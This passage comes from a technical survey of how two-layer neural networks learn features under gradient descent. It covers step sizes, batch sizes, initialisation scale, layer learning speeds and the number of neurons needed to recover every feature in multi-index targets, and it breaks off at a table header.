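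The change between the two step sizes is gradual. Let η = m^α, with α between 0 and 1/2, and expand the neuron's output in powers of its shift. The term of degree j contains (η c_i)^j (β·x)^j and has size m^(−j(1/2 − α)). As a rank-one part of the matrix of all neuron outputs on all examples, it stands out from the random background only if its entries are larger than about m^(−1/2), which requires

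α > (j − 1)/(2j)

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, proved that each such part corresponds to a polynomial feature, and that together these parts determine how much the step improves the training and test errors. With m = 10,000 and constants left out:

| α | η | Distance a neuron moves | Functions of β·x that become available |
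|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Linear |
| Just above 1/4 | 10 | 0.1 | Squares |
| Just above 1/3 | 22 | 0.2 | Cubes |
| 1/2 | 100 | 1 | General nonlinear functions |

All these functions depend on the same number β·x. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) points out that only one direction stands out in the gradient, even when several stand out in the neurons' outputs. For the largest step, *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) derives the exact test error and finds that the network can fit non-polynomial functions along the gradient's direction.

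### How large a batch one step needs

If a target has information exponent k (with several features, the lowest degree in its expansion), its pull on a randomly initialised neuron is about d^(−(k−1)/2). The noise is an average of b vectors of length about √d in nearly random directions, so its length is about √(d/b). Comparing the squares gives

signal: d^(−(k−1))

noise: d/b

The signal matches the noise only when b is of order d^k. At d = 1,000 that is 1,000 examples for k = 1, a million for k = 2 and a billion for k = 3, while online SGD needs about 1,000, 7,000 and a million. The step must also be large enough for the weak signal to compete with the neuron's initial weights, which requires η c_i of order d^((k−1)/2). With c_i about 1/√m, this gives

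η = √m · d^((k−1)/2)

For k = 1 this is the large step of Ba and colleagues.

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, proved both directions of this result. With b of order d^k and this step size (m·d^((k−1)/2) in their convention), the neurons gain an overlap that does not shrink as d grows. With only d^(k−δ) examples, no step size gives a neuron an overlap much above d^(−δ/2), or much above the random level d^(−1/2) if δ exceeds 1. A single step uses data inefficiently, but computers can process all its examples in parallel. Dandi and colleagues estimate that the step takes time of about d + log b when many machines share the work, compared with at least d^(k/2+1) for SGD methods that process one example at a time.

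The same expansion explains why a batch of order d can teach the network only one direction. The degree-1 part of the average gradient is a fixed vector, the same for all neurons. The degree-2 part depends on the neuron's starting weights. For the target h_2(v_1·x) + h_2(v_2·x), it pulls neuron i along

q_i1 v_1 + q_i2 v_2

where q_i1 and q_i2 are its random initial overlaps. Different neurons therefore move in different directions within the plane of the features. These overlaps are only about d^(−1/2), which is why the step needs order d² examples. Dandi and colleagues call this specialisation, but what they prove is weaker than one neuron per feature: the neurons together span the space of the features that appear at the lowest degree.

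More data doesn't help if the target also has a degree-1 term. That term's pull is about √d times stronger than the degree-2 pull, so after one step all neurons still lie close to a single line. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* addresses this by estimating the linear part of the target from the data, subtracting it from the labels before the step and adding it back to the final prediction. Dandi and colleagues tested this method with 1,024 ReLU neurons at d = 512, on a two-feature target with terms of degrees 1, 2 and 4. Without the subtraction, the test error stayed at the level expected from learning one direction, even with the largest batches, which exceeded d² examples. With it, the network beat a quadratic kernel once the batch reached about d² examples. Networks with 512 neurons or fewer did not beat that kernel even with the subtraction.

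Dandi and colleagues also plotted the gradients of 40 neurons for targets of the form h_k(v_1·x) + h_k(v_2·x). For k = 1, the gradients stayed on the diagonal between the two features, with d² examples at d = 512 and with d³ examples at d = 128. For k = 2, they spread over the plane with d² examples, and for k = 3, they did so only with d³. For k = 4, they spread slightly with d³ examples, fewer than the theory requires, which Dandi and colleagues attribute to the small dimension.

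### What further steps on fresh batches add

With a few more steps, each on a fresh batch of order d, the network can learn features that it would not learn from a single such step. As with online SGD on staircase targets, directions learned early help the network find others. Dandi and colleagues proved that each step adds exactly those directions on which the target depends linearly once the coordinates along the learned directions are fixed. This is a version of the staircase condition that does not depend on the choice of axes. The theorem covers a fixed number of neurons and steps, with polynomial targets and activations.

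Two similar targets show the difference. Write z_1 and z_2 for the coordinates along the features, and let u = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 and w = (z_1 − z_2)/√2. Then

z_1 + z_2 + z_1² − z_2² = √2 u + 2uw

z_1 + z_2 + z_1² + z_2² = √2 u + u² + w²

In both cases the first step learns the direction of u. For the first target, the second step learns the direction of w, because w appears linearly once u is fixed. For the second target, w appears only as a square, and no fixed number of steps on batches of order d is enough to learn it. In simulations at d = 512, repeated steps kept lowering the test error on the first target but hardly lowered it on a symmetric target of the second kind. On a three-feature target, z_1/3 + 2z_1z_2/3 + z_2z_3, the network learned one new direction in each of three steps on batches of 4d examples.

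A wide network can also fit some terms that combine a learned direction with an unlearned one. With a fixed number of neurons m, the fitted network can depend only on the directions it has learned. If m grows in proportion to d, it can also fit terms that are linear in the other directions, with coefficients that vary with the learned direction. After one step on the target z_1 + z_1z_2, the neurons have learned only z_1, yet in simulations at d = 256 the fitted network had a much lower error than one with random first-layer weights. The step brought no improvement on z_1 + z_2z_3, because z_2 and z_3 are both unlearned.

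### Two large steps in a wide network

*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* works out how large two steps must be when n, d and m grow in proportion. It uses the correlation loss, second-layer weights of about 1/√m, and learning rates

η_1 = m^α1 and η_2 = m^α2

with both exponents at least 0 and below 1/2. (These exponents are unrelated to the Hermite coefficients α_j.) The first step adds η_1 c_i μ β·x to the input of neuron i. Expanding the slope in the second gradient in powers of this shift gives moves of the form

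η_2 c_i (η_1 c_i)^j β_j, with β_j = average of y (β·x)^j x

The term j = 0 repeats the linear direction, and each j from 1 upwards can add a new one. Across all neurons, the term for j has an operator norm of about m^(α2 − j(1/2 − α1)). The initial weight matrix has a norm of order 1, so the new direction is visible only if

j ≤ α2 / (1/2 − α1)

The number of new directions is this ratio rounded down, or the degree of the activation minus 1 if that is smaller. If α1 + α2 is below 1/2, there are no new directions, and two steps on the same batch are equivalent to one step at rate η_1 + η_2. So if the first step was of order 1, no second step in this range helps. At α1 = 0.3 and α2 = 0.4, the ratio is 2. As α1 approaches 1/2, any fixed positive α2 eventually reveals every direction the activation allows.

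Visible directions are useful only if they overlap with target features. When the target is a sum of single-feature functions, a second step on a fresh batch misses every feature whose function lacks a degree-1 term, for any exponents, but it can separate features whose functions have one. For the target z_1 + z_2 + z_1² − z_2², β points along v_1 + v_2 and β_1 along v_1 − v_2, so the second step reveals the full plane spanned by v_1 and v_2 once α1 + α2 reaches 1/2.

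If the second step reuses the first batch, β·x contains a multiple of the example's own label, and powers of y enter the gradient. With φ = d/n and the target z³ − 3z, the inner product of β_1 with v tends to φ times the average of zy², which is zero. For β_2 the limit is φ² times the average of zy³, or 324φ². The network therefore needs j = 2, which requires

2α1 + α2 ≥ 1

and, since α2 is below 1/2, an α1 above 1/4. For an even target such as z² or h_4, all these averages vanish, so no choice of exponents helps.

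A simulation on the target z³ − 3z used 20,000 tanh neurons and 40,000 examples, with d = 14,000, α1 = 0.3 and α2 = 0.4. The second-strongest direction of the weight matrix aligned with v when the batch was reused, but no direction did with fresh batches. This alignment is a property of the whole matrix, and a single neuron's overlap with v may stay of the same order as a random neuron's. At these exponents the useful term has a norm of order 1 spread over m neurons, so it moves each neuron by only about 1/√m.

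### Where larger batches stop saving steps

Most practical batch sizes lie between one example and the d^k that a single step needs. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning and Information Exponents*, analysed this range for one neuron and one feature, with a fresh batch of b examples at every step. Averaging leaves the signal ηq^(k−1) unchanged but reduces the overlap lost to noise from η²dq to η²(d/b)q. For k ≥ 2 the largest safe learning rate at a random start therefore rises from d^(−k/2) to

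η ~ b · d^(−k/2)

For k ≥ 3 the number of steps is d^(k/2−1)/η up to logarithms, so it falls to

T ~ d^(k−1)/b

In this range, the total number of examples, bT, stays at d^(k−1), so doubling the batch size b halves the number of steps T.

With the squared loss, larger batches stop reducing the number of steps at b = d^(k/2), where η reaches order 1. The gradient of this loss includes a term from the network's output f(x). On average, this term points along the neuron's current weight vector, and averaging over more examples doesn't shrink it. When η is well above 1, the term dominates the update and mostly rescales or flips the neuron instead of turning it. The learning rate therefore has to stay at order 1, so the number of steps stays at about d^(k/2−1) and batches larger than d^(k/2) only use more data.

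The correlation loss has no such term. With it, the number of steps keeps falling as 1/b until b is just below d^(k−1), where a power of log d steps is enough. Near the end of the search, a single step then takes the neuron from a small overlap to a substantial one. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, without constants and logarithms:

| Batch size b | Steps, squared loss | Examples, squared loss | Steps, correlation loss | Examples, correlation loss |
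|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 31,600 | 32 | 1 million | 32 | 1 million |
| 316,000 | 32 | 10 million | 3 | 1 million |

Going from a few steps to exactly one would take a billion examples, about d times as much data. For k = 1 and k = 2, the two losses don't differ in this way. Batches of order d already reduce the number of steps to a power of log d, and larger batches save few additional steps.

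The theorems cover weak recovery only. In simulations with the target h_3, training with the correlation loss left the initial plateau sooner but then failed to fit the target, so Arnaboldi and colleagues suggest switching to the squared loss after the search. The squared loss can also avoid the limit at d^(k/2) if the second layer starts small enough for the two losses to behave alike. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the same powers of d for any fixed number of neurons and features. A network of 30 neurons trained on tanh(z_1z_2z_3) at d = 512 needed fewer steps with larger batches.

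## Initialisation scale and the relative speed of the two layers

Most of the conditions so far come from analysing one neuron at a time. Under the squared loss, however, neurons affect one another through the network's output f(x). Many theorems assume starting weights small enough that f(x) is negligible at first, so each neuron initially responds only to its own correlation with the target. With larger starting weights, neurons interact from the first step, and features emerge through competition between them.

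### Growth from a small start

Consider a network in which each neuron contributes |w|² σ(u·x) to the output, where |w| is the length of its weight vector and u is its direction. If σ is ReLU or the absolute value, this is an ordinary two-layer network whose second-layer weights equal the lengths of the first-layer weight vectors. Suppose the target is a single neuron σ(v·x), and keep only the lowest degree k of its Hermite expansion. As long as f(x) is negligible, gradient flow on the average loss gives

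dq/dt = k α_k² q^(k−1) (1 − q²)

d|w|/dt = 2 α_k² q^k |w|

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Neither equation involves the other neurons, and the one for the overlap q does not involve |w|. Together they imply that |w| grows in proportion to (1 − q²)^(−1/k). For k = 4, the neuron is only 1.5 times its starting length when q reaches 0.9. It therefore finds its direction while it is still small, and then grows exponentially.

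Both stages follow the growth equation

dx/dt = a x^p

with p = 1 for the length of an aligned neuron and p = k − 1 for a small overlap. Starting from x_0, x reaches 1 after a time of

p = 1: log(1/x_0) / a

p > 1: (x_0^(−(p−1)) − 1) / ((p − 1) a)

For a = 1, the waiting times are:

| Starting size x_0 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 500,000 |

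Making the initial weights ten times smaller therefore delays the growth of an aligned neuron by a constant amount. A smaller initial overlap instead multiplies the length of the search phase, which is why that phase is so long for k ≥ 3.

The exponent also determines how much a larger starting value helps a neuron. Suppose one neuron starts at 0.01 and another at 0.02. For p = 1, the larger one stays twice as large. For p = 2, the larger one reaches 1 at time 49, when the smaller one has grown to about 0.02. With higher degrees, the few neurons with the largest random starting values therefore align long before the rest.

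A target with a large mean undermines this approach. If the target is a sum of P equally strong neurons, the target's constant term makes every neuron grow at rate 2α_0²P, whatever the neuron's direction. Finding the individual features can take time of order P, and by then the weights would have grown by a factor of roughly e^(P²), ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. To keep f(x) negligible for that long with P = 20, the weights would have to start at around e^(−400). The problem does not arise in the small-initialisation theorem of Ren and colleagues, because they assume a lowest degree above 2.

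### Shrinking the weights or shrinking the output

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight in both layers by λ multiplies the output by λ². Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, prove that the following two changes have exactly the same effect throughout training:

- multiplying the starting weights by λ and the learning rate by λ²;
- multiplying the output by λ² and leaving the learning rate at η.

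To see why, let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the output, times the gradient of the unscaled output. In the network with the smaller output, the chain rule adds a factor λ², so the weights move by ηλ²g. In the network with the smaller weights, the gradient is λg, because each layer's gradient is proportional to the weights of the other layer. At the learning rate λ²η, these weights move by ηλ³g. This is λ times the move in the first network, so the weights stay λ times those of the first network. For L layers, the output factor is λ^L. The proof requires an activation that scales with its input, so it does not cover erf or tanh.

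A large initialisation scale λ leads to the kernel regime. Suppose the network averages its m neurons, and the weights in both layers are of order λ. If every neuron changes by a fraction δ of its size, the output can change by about λ²δ. Fitting labels of order 1 then requires a relative change of only about 1/λ², so the first-layer weights barely move when λ is large. Replacing the factor 1/m with the 1/√m of lazy training corresponds to λ = m^(1/4), which is 10 when m = 10,000.

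Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, point out that the standard initialisations in deep-learning software give second-layer weights of order 1/√m, so training approaches a kernel method as the width m grows. Whether an initial scale counts as small therefore depends on the width and on the factor multiplying the output.

### From a standard start: mean, subspace, features

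*Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses squared-loss training without small initialisation. The target is the sum σ(v_1·x) + … + σ(v_P·x), and the network averages m neurons of the form |w|² σ(u·x). Every neuron starts with a length of about 1. The paper calls this standard initialisation, but the 1/m factor from averaging keeps the network out of the kernel regime, whereas software defaults do not.

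The activation is even, for example the absolute value. The theorem also covers ReLU if the neurons start in pairs w and −w. Only even degrees then appear in the Hermite expansion, and the network learns them in order. The last column gives each part's share of the target's mean square for the absolute value and P = 20:

| What the network learns | Degrees | Time, up to logarithms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
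| The mean | 0 | 1/P | 97.2% |
| The subspace of the features | 2 | 1 | 2.4% |
| The individual features | 4 and higher | P | 0.3% |

More than 99% of the loss is therefore gone before any neuron has specialised.

Let M be the average squared length of the neurons. M starts at about 1, but matching the mean requires M = P. During the first stage the constant term dominates, and all neurons grow by nearly the same factor without changing direction. By a rough calculation, ordinary gradient descent overshoots the mean in this stage unless η is below 1/(2α_0²P), so the last stage takes at least about P² steps, up to logarithmic factors.

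Once M is close to P, the total weight can hardly change, and learning consists of redistributing it. Let F be the average squared weight on one feature and E the average squared weight on one irrelevant direction, so that M = PF + (d − P)E. Then, approximately,

dF/dt = 2F [C + 2α_2²(1 − F)]

dE/dt = 2E C

where C = 2α_0²(P − M) minus the rate of weight decay (a steady shrinkage of all weights). The term C is common to both equations and keeps the total in check. The features have an additional growth term, so as F rises, C turns more negative and E shrinks. The ratio E/F falls at a rate of 4α_2²(1 − F). At the start, irrelevant directions hold about d/P times as much weight as the features, and emptying them takes a time of order log d.

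During this stage, a neuron's direction within the subspace stays almost fixed. Its typical overlap with a single feature rises from about d^(−1/2) to about P^(−1/2) only because the irrelevant part disappears. With d = 100 and P = 20, the overlap rises from 0.10 to 0.22.

The degree-4 term then separates the features. For a neuron with a small overlap q with one of them,

d(q²)/dt ≈ 8 α_4² (q²)²

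which is the growth equation with p = 2. Among m neurons, the best starting value of q² is about 2 log m / P, so the first neurons align after a time of order P/log m. They still hold little of the total weight at that point. A second competition follows, in which the aligned neurons take over the weight of the unaligned ones through an advantage from the terms of degree 4 and higher. Analyses from a small start miss both competitions, because there a neuron can grow without displacing any other.

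Weight decay speeds up the takeover by holding F slightly below 1, so the features keep their advantage and the competing weight decays exponentially. Without weight decay, the advantage vanishes as F approaches 1, and in a simplified model of the competition the competing weight decays only as 1/t. The proof uses weight decay until the end of the second competition, then switches it off to remove the small bias it leaves in the fit.

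The theorem requires a width of at least d³ and about d^(3+c) examples, where c is any small positive constant. Zhou, Xu and colleagues describe both bounds as sufficient but not optimal. The bounds come mainly from the step that compares the real network with a symmetrised version, which contains extra copies of each neuron with flipped signs and permuted irrelevant coordinates. The theorem also applies to a modified gradient flow, in which the learning rate of the largest neurons is multiplied by m for a short time after the first neurons have aligned.

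The strictest condition is that the number of features, P, must lie between (log d)² and (log d)³, with further factors of (log P)² on both sides. Taken literally, these inequalities allow a P above 1 only if d is below 8 or above e^(1,000,000), so the theorem describes a limit that no real network approaches.

A simulation gives more direct evidence about practical sizes. It used ordinary gradient descent with d = 100, P = 20, m = 250 and n = 50,000, compared with d³ = 1,000,000. The loss fell in the predicted order, and the weight moved from the irrelevant directions into the subspace, then gathered on neurons aligned with individual features. At least in this run, the stages did not depend on the modified learning rate or the very large width.

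### When the second layer learns faster

In the networks of Zhou, Xu and colleagues, a neuron's length also sets its second-layer weight. If the two layers have separate weights, their relative speed must also be chosen, and it depends on the initialisation even when both layers use the same learning rate. Suppose the second-layer weights start at ρ times the size of the first-layer vectors, with ρ < 1. Each layer's gradient is proportional to the size of the other layer, so relative to its own size, the second layer changes 1/ρ² times as fast as the first. Luo and colleagues derive this by rescaling both layers of a ReLU network to standard size. In LeCun's widely used initialisation, first-layer vectors have length 1 and second-layer weights are about 1/√m, so the second layer changes m times as fast.

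Berthier and colleagues study the effect of this speed on a single-index target g(v·x). Their network averages m neurons with first-layer weights of length 1 and second-layer weights c_i of order 1. The parameter ε is the first layer's learning rate divided by the second layer's, so a small ε means a fast second layer. They let d and m go to infinity before making ε small, which excludes ε = 1/m. In this limit each neuron has only two variables:

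ε dc_i/dt = α_0 R_0 + α_1 R_1 q_i + α_2 R_2 q_i² + …

dq_i/dt = c_i (1 − q_i²) (α_1 R_1 + 2α_2 R_2 q_i + …)

Here R_j = g_j − α_j · (average of c_i q_i^j) is the part of the target's degree-j coefficient g_j that the network has not yet fitted. All overlaps start at zero.

The growth equation explains the order in which the degrees are learned. The constant term needs only the second layer, which fits it in a time of order ε, up to a logarithm. For the linear term, c pushes q and q pushes c, and both grow exponentially at a rate of α_1 g_1/√ε, with q about √ε times c. The linear term is fitted when the average of cq is of order 1, which requires c to grow to about ε^(−1/4). This takes a time of

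√ε log(1/ε) / (4 α_1 g_1)

and leaves the overlaps at about ε^(1/4). If the terms already learned are ignored, a term of degree l ≥ 2 then makes q grow at a rate of about q^l/√ε, which is the growth equation with p = l. Starting from the overlap left by the previous degree, this takes a time of order ε^(1/(2l)). Without constants, apart from the ¼ in the linear time:

| Degree | Time | ε = 0.001 | ε = 10^-6 | Overlap afterwards, ε = 10^-6 |
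|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¼ √ε log(1/ε) | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 2 | ε^(1/4) | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 3 | ε^(1/6) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 4 | ε^(1/8) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Berthier and colleagues conjecture that learning follows this sequence for a range of targets and activations, and they call it the canonical learning order. The overlaps remain fairly small while the fit improves, because large second-layer weights compensate for them. But the overlaps do not shrink with d, so the network achieves weak recovery as soon as it has fitted the linear term.

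A smaller ε separates the stages but does not reduce the number of steps. The second layer becomes unstable if its learning rate, η/ε, is too large, so η must shrink in proportion to ε. At ε = 10^-6, a time of 0.03 corresponds to about 30,000 steps.

The conjecture covers only targets that are easy in the sense of the information exponent. Without a degree-1 term in the target, overlaps that start at zero stay at zero. A missing degree in the activation also breaks the sequence, because the network can never fit that degree of the target. For targets that follow the order, the times don't depend on d, and Berthier and colleagues conclude that online SGD needs a number of examples proportional to d. The constant can be very large, because their error bounds grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

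Their simulations used 10 ReLU neurons and a target of degree 2. The stages overlapped at ε = 0.001 and were clearly separate at ε = 10^-6. They did not observe higher degrees, which would require a much smaller ε and far longer simulations.

*Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Gerbelot and Mourrat, 2026) proves the first part of the conjecture. If all Hermite coefficients of the target and the activation are positive, the network fits the constant term to a precision of nearly ε within a time of about ε log(1/ε)/α_0². It fits the linear term within the conjectured time, including the factor of ¼. These results hold for gradient flow on the average loss in the limit of infinite width and dimension.

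The quadratic stage turned out differently from the conjecture, which rests on equations that drop the constant and linear terms once the network has fitted them. After the linear stage, the unfitted part R_1 can still be as large as about ε^(1/4), while c has grown to about ε^(−1/4). The product c R_1 can therefore be of order 1, as large as the quadratic term that drives learning. Gerbelot and Mourrat prove that the constant and linear terms act as constraints during the onset of this stage, holding the averages of c and cq at the values already learned.

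In their simulations at ε = 10^-5 and 10^-6, the equations without these constraints predicted the rapid growth of the quadratic component much too early. With the constraints, a small fraction of neurons grew strongly and the rest rearranged themselves to preserve the constant and linear terms. As in the competition between neurons from a standard start, what the network has already fitted limits how it can learn the rest. The theorem covers training only through the beginning of the quadratic stage, and only for a version of the equations without higher-degree terms. The times at which the network fully learns the quadratic and higher-degree terms therefore remain conjectures.

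### Early alignment and the risk of a small start

With a fixed dataset, very small initial weights can prevent a network from fitting its data. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, study ReLU networks whose weights in both layers start at about λ/√m, where m is the width. While the output is negligible, a neuron with a positive second-layer weight turns towards the average of y_k x_k over the examples that activate it, where x_k is an input and y_k its label, so such neurons turn the same way if the same examples activate them. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, for small λ and under a condition that excludes saddle points, nearly all active neurons line up with a few directions before any of them grows large. This early alignment lasts for a time proportional to log(1/λ), and how small λ must be depends on the data but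 not on the width.

They then give an example with three data points. The inputs are −0.9, 0 and 0.9, each with an extra coordinate of 1 that acts as a bias, and the labels are 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly with a V-shaped function. From a small initialisation, however, every active neuron with a positive second-layer weight aligns with the same direction, which activates it on all three points, so together these neurons act as one linear function. The theorem shows that, no matter how many neurons the network has, training then converges to the least-squares line, which here is a constant output of 0.7.

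To escape, the network would need a neuron with a positive second-layer weight that is active on only one of the outer points, and early alignment has removed all such neurons. Neurons with negative weights cannot replace them, because if they lowered the output at the middle point by some amount, they would lower the outputs at the two outer points by at least twice that amount in total, and those outputs are already too low.

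Earlier theorems guarantee that infinitely wide networks keep neurons in all directions and do not get stuck in this way if the activation is differentiable, or if it is ReLU and there are infinitely many examples. In the three-point example, the network does fit the data if the first-layer weights start larger than the second-layer ones, because some second-layer weights then change sign early on. Boursier and Flammarion expect similar failures for many datasets with at least as many examples as input dimensions, and in a further experiment the network ended with the equivalent of 5 neurons when the data required 8. They also suggest that such solutions may still predict well on new data because they are simple, even though they do not fit the training set.

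Yeom and colleagues measured how output scale affects test accuracy by training image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, to at least 99% training accuracy at different scales. An intermediate scale gave the best test accuracy for every architecture. One network reached 59.8% with an output multiplier of 1/16, compared with 53.6% at the default of 1.

They explain this with a two-layer ReLU network that separates two Gaussian clusters. When the initial weights are small, its neurons align with the sample mean of a class, and the remaining angle to that mean shrinks like √λ. The sample mean deviates from the true direction because the dataset is finite. If λ is too small, the network reproduces this deviation, and if λ is too large, it fits the noise in individual examples. In simulations with 50 examples, d = 128 and 64 neurons, the error was lowest at an intermediate λ.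 When there is enough data for the sample mean to match the true direction, the best starting scale in their analysis is zero.

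## How many neurons are needed to recover every feature

A network with exactly as many neurons as the target has features can represent the target perfectly, but only if each neuron finds a different feature, which random starting directions don't guarantee. The number of spare neurons needed depends on the loss, because the loss determines whether a neuron can settle on a feature that another neuron has already found.

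### Why one neuron per feature is risky

Suppose the target has 100 perpendicular features of equal strength and an even link function with k > 2, so the sign of an overlap doesn't matter. Under the correlation loss, each neuron trains independently and turns towards the feature with which it has the largest starting overlap. This is equally likely to be any of the 100 features, so the probability that none of 100 neurons turns towards a given feature is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A network with 100 neurons therefore misses about 37 features on average.

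This is the coupon collector's problem, in which it takes about P log P random draws to collect all of P distinct items. For P = 100 features, that is 461 neurons, which still leaves one feature unrecovered on average. A 95% chance of recovering all 100 requires about 760 neurons.

The squared loss prevents this duplication because fitted features drop out of the error. But with 100 neurons, the last free neuron has to learn the last remaining feature, however small their overlap. For k = 4, the search time is proportional to 1/q², where q is the starting overlap. The largest of the 10,000 starting overlaps is about 3.9/√d, while the last pair's overlap is below 0.67/√d more than half the time. In those cases, the last feature takes more than 30 times as long to find as the first. The same rough estimate gives a factor of about 3 with 461 neurons. For odd k, the last overlap may also have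 the wrong sign, in which case the neuron never finds the feature.

### Recovery times and the matching of neurons to features

The main theorem of Ren and colleagues gives the most complete joint condition in this field, covering input dimension, neuron count, initialisation scale, learning rate and training length. The target is additive with strengths a_1, …, a_P, and k is even and greater than 2. As in the analysis of small initialisation, each neuron contributes |w|² σ(u·x), where σ is also the target's link function. Online SGD on the squared loss trains both layers at once.

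The growth equation for a small overlap q now includes the strength a of the feature:

dq/dt = k α_k² a q^(k−1)

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Starting from q_0, the neuron aligns with the feature after a number of steps equal to

T = 1 / (k(k−2) α_k² a η q_0^(k−2))

A feature of half the strength takes twice as long. For k = 4, halving the starting overlap makes the search four times longer.

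For k = 4, the squared overlap after a fraction s of this time is q_0²/(1 − s). It has doubled by the halfway point, grown tenfold by 90% and a hundredfold by 99%, so nearly all the growth comes at the end. The theorem shows that the squared overlap stays below d^(-1/2) until just before T, and that soon after T the neuron points almost exactly along the feature and |w|² is close to a.

These times also determine which neuron finds which feature. Calculate a q_0^(k−2) for every pair of a neuron and a feature. The largest value identifies the feature that the network learns first and the neuron that learns it. Remove both, find the largest remaining value, and continue until no features are left. As an example, take three neurons, two features of equal strength and k = 4, with these starting overlaps in units of d^(-1/2):

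| Neuron | Overlap with v_1 | Overlap with v_2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Neuron A aligns with v_1 first. By then B's squared overlap with v_1 has grown about fivefold but is still of order 1/d, and B is no longer pulled toward v_1. Neuron C takes four times as long to align with v_2, because its initial overlap with v_2 is half of A's with v_1. B remains unused, although it started closer to v_1 than C did to either feature. Under the correlation loss, B would also have aligned with v_1.

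In the theorem, the squared length of every unused neuron stays below a high power of 1/d until the network has recovered the last of the chosen features. These neurons contribute almost nothing to the output, so one could delete them at that point.

### The conditions on dimension, learning rate and starting scale

The matching is reliable only if competing overlaps do not start too close together. If B had started at 1.999 instead of 1.8, its squared overlap would have grown a thousandfold by the time A aligned, and at d = 1,000 both neurons would have turned towards v_1. The input dimension must therefore be large compared with the inverse of the smallest relative lead, Δ.

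This lead can be tiny. For each feature, every pair of neurons is a possible close race, which makes about m²P comparisons. The chance that two random overlaps differ by less than a small fraction Δ is itself about Δ. To avoid a closer race with probability 1 − δ, Ren and colleagues therefore set Δ to about δ/(m²P) when m is at least P. Write A for the sum of the strengths and a_min for the weakest strength among the features to be recovered. Up to constants and logarithms, their condition on the input dimension is then

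d ≥ (A/a_min)⁴ Δ^(-8)

With equal strengths, A is √P and a_min is 1/√P. If m is close to P, the condition becomes d ≥ P^28 for a fixed failure probability, so d must be at least about 270 million for two features and 10^56 for a hundred. The proof therefore covers only targets whose number of features is a very small power of d. The paper's simulation, with d = 2,048 and P = 1,024, is far outside this range, yet its loss fell at roughly the predicted rate.

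Close races also limit the learning rate. For a single feature, the accumulated noise η√T only has to stay below the starting overlap of about d^(-1/2). With competing neurons it has to stay below a fraction Δ of that overlap, or it could change the winner. Since T is about d^(k/2−1)/(aη), this requires

η ≲ a_min Δ² d^(-k/2)

The theorem divides this by further powers of m and P, because the gradient noise grows with the sum of the strengths and the bound must hold for all neurons at once. A separate limit depends on the final accuracy.

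The weights must start with length d^(-C), for a large constant C, so that the network's output stays negligible until a neuron has aligned. Aligned neurons grow exponentially, so starting this small adds only about log d to the search time of d^(k/2−1).

Under these conditions, spare neurons increase the required dimension because they add close races. Doubling m makes Δ four times smaller, which multiplies the required dimension by 2^16, or about 65,000. The powers are this large because the conditions cover even the closest race in the network, and they are probably much larger than necessary.

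### Where P log P comes from

The theorem requires at least order P log(P/δ) neurons, where δ is the failure probability. Ren and colleagues prove that this is enough by considering the best few neurons for each feature. Let K be log(P/δ), which is about 9 for P = 100 and δ = 1%. A feature has a good match if at least one of its K best neurons has not already been matched to an earlier feature.

Other features take at most P neurons, so the chance that a given neuron is already taken is at most P/(m − P). With m = 4P, this is 1/3, and the chance that all nine neurons are taken is at most about 0.00005. Over 100 features, this adds up to at most about 0.5%, so 400 neurons would be enough for this step.

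The logarithm comes from the size of the starting overlap. Among m random neurons, the K-th best squared overlap with a feature is at least about log(m/K)/d. This bound equals (log P)/d when m is P log(P/δ), so the extra neurons guarantee every feature a starting overlap somewhat above the random level. The dependence on P is close to optimal because a network can't recover more separate features than it has neurons.

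With the proof's explicit constants, 4P log(P/δ) is about 3,700 neurons for P = 100. The proof also requires

m/(log m)³ ≥ 512 (log(P/δ))²

At P = 100, this condition requires about 330 million neurons. It becomes negligible as P grows, but it remains the stricter of the two until P reaches tens of millions. P log P therefore describes how the required width grows, but the theorem doesn't establish that 461 or 3,700 neurons are enough for 100 features.

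The condition also depends on the small initialisation. With a standard initialisation, where neurons compete for a fixed total weight, the theorem of Zhou, Xu and colleagues requires at least d³ neurons.

### Weak features need more examples, not exponentially more neurons

Online SGD uses one example per step, so the recovery time is also the sample size. The informal statement of the theorem appears with a sample size proportional to a_min², probably through a lost minus sign, while a later remark has a_min^(-2). The formula for T supports the remark. T is proportional to 1/(a_min η), and η must itself be proportional to a_min. With q_0 about d^(-1/2), this gives

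n ~ a_min^(-2) d^(k−1)

times a power of P. If the weakest feature is ten times weaker, the network needs about a hundred times as many examples.

Earlier work paid for weak features with neurons. *Learning sum of diverse features* trained the first layer with the correlation loss and then fitted the second. Under that loss, a neuron turns to a weak feature only if its starting overlap with it exceeds its overlap with every strong feature by a factor of

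r = (a_max/a_min)^(1/(k−2))

where a_max is the largest strength. The largest of P random overlaps is about √(2 log P / d), and the chance that a given overlap exceeds r times this value is roughly P^(−r²). The network therefore needs about P^(r²) neurons for one of them to find the weak feature. The following numbers are for P = 100, without constants:

| Strongest/weakest feature | Correlation loss, k = 4 | Correlation loss, k = 6 | Squared loss, P log P |
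|---|---|---|---|
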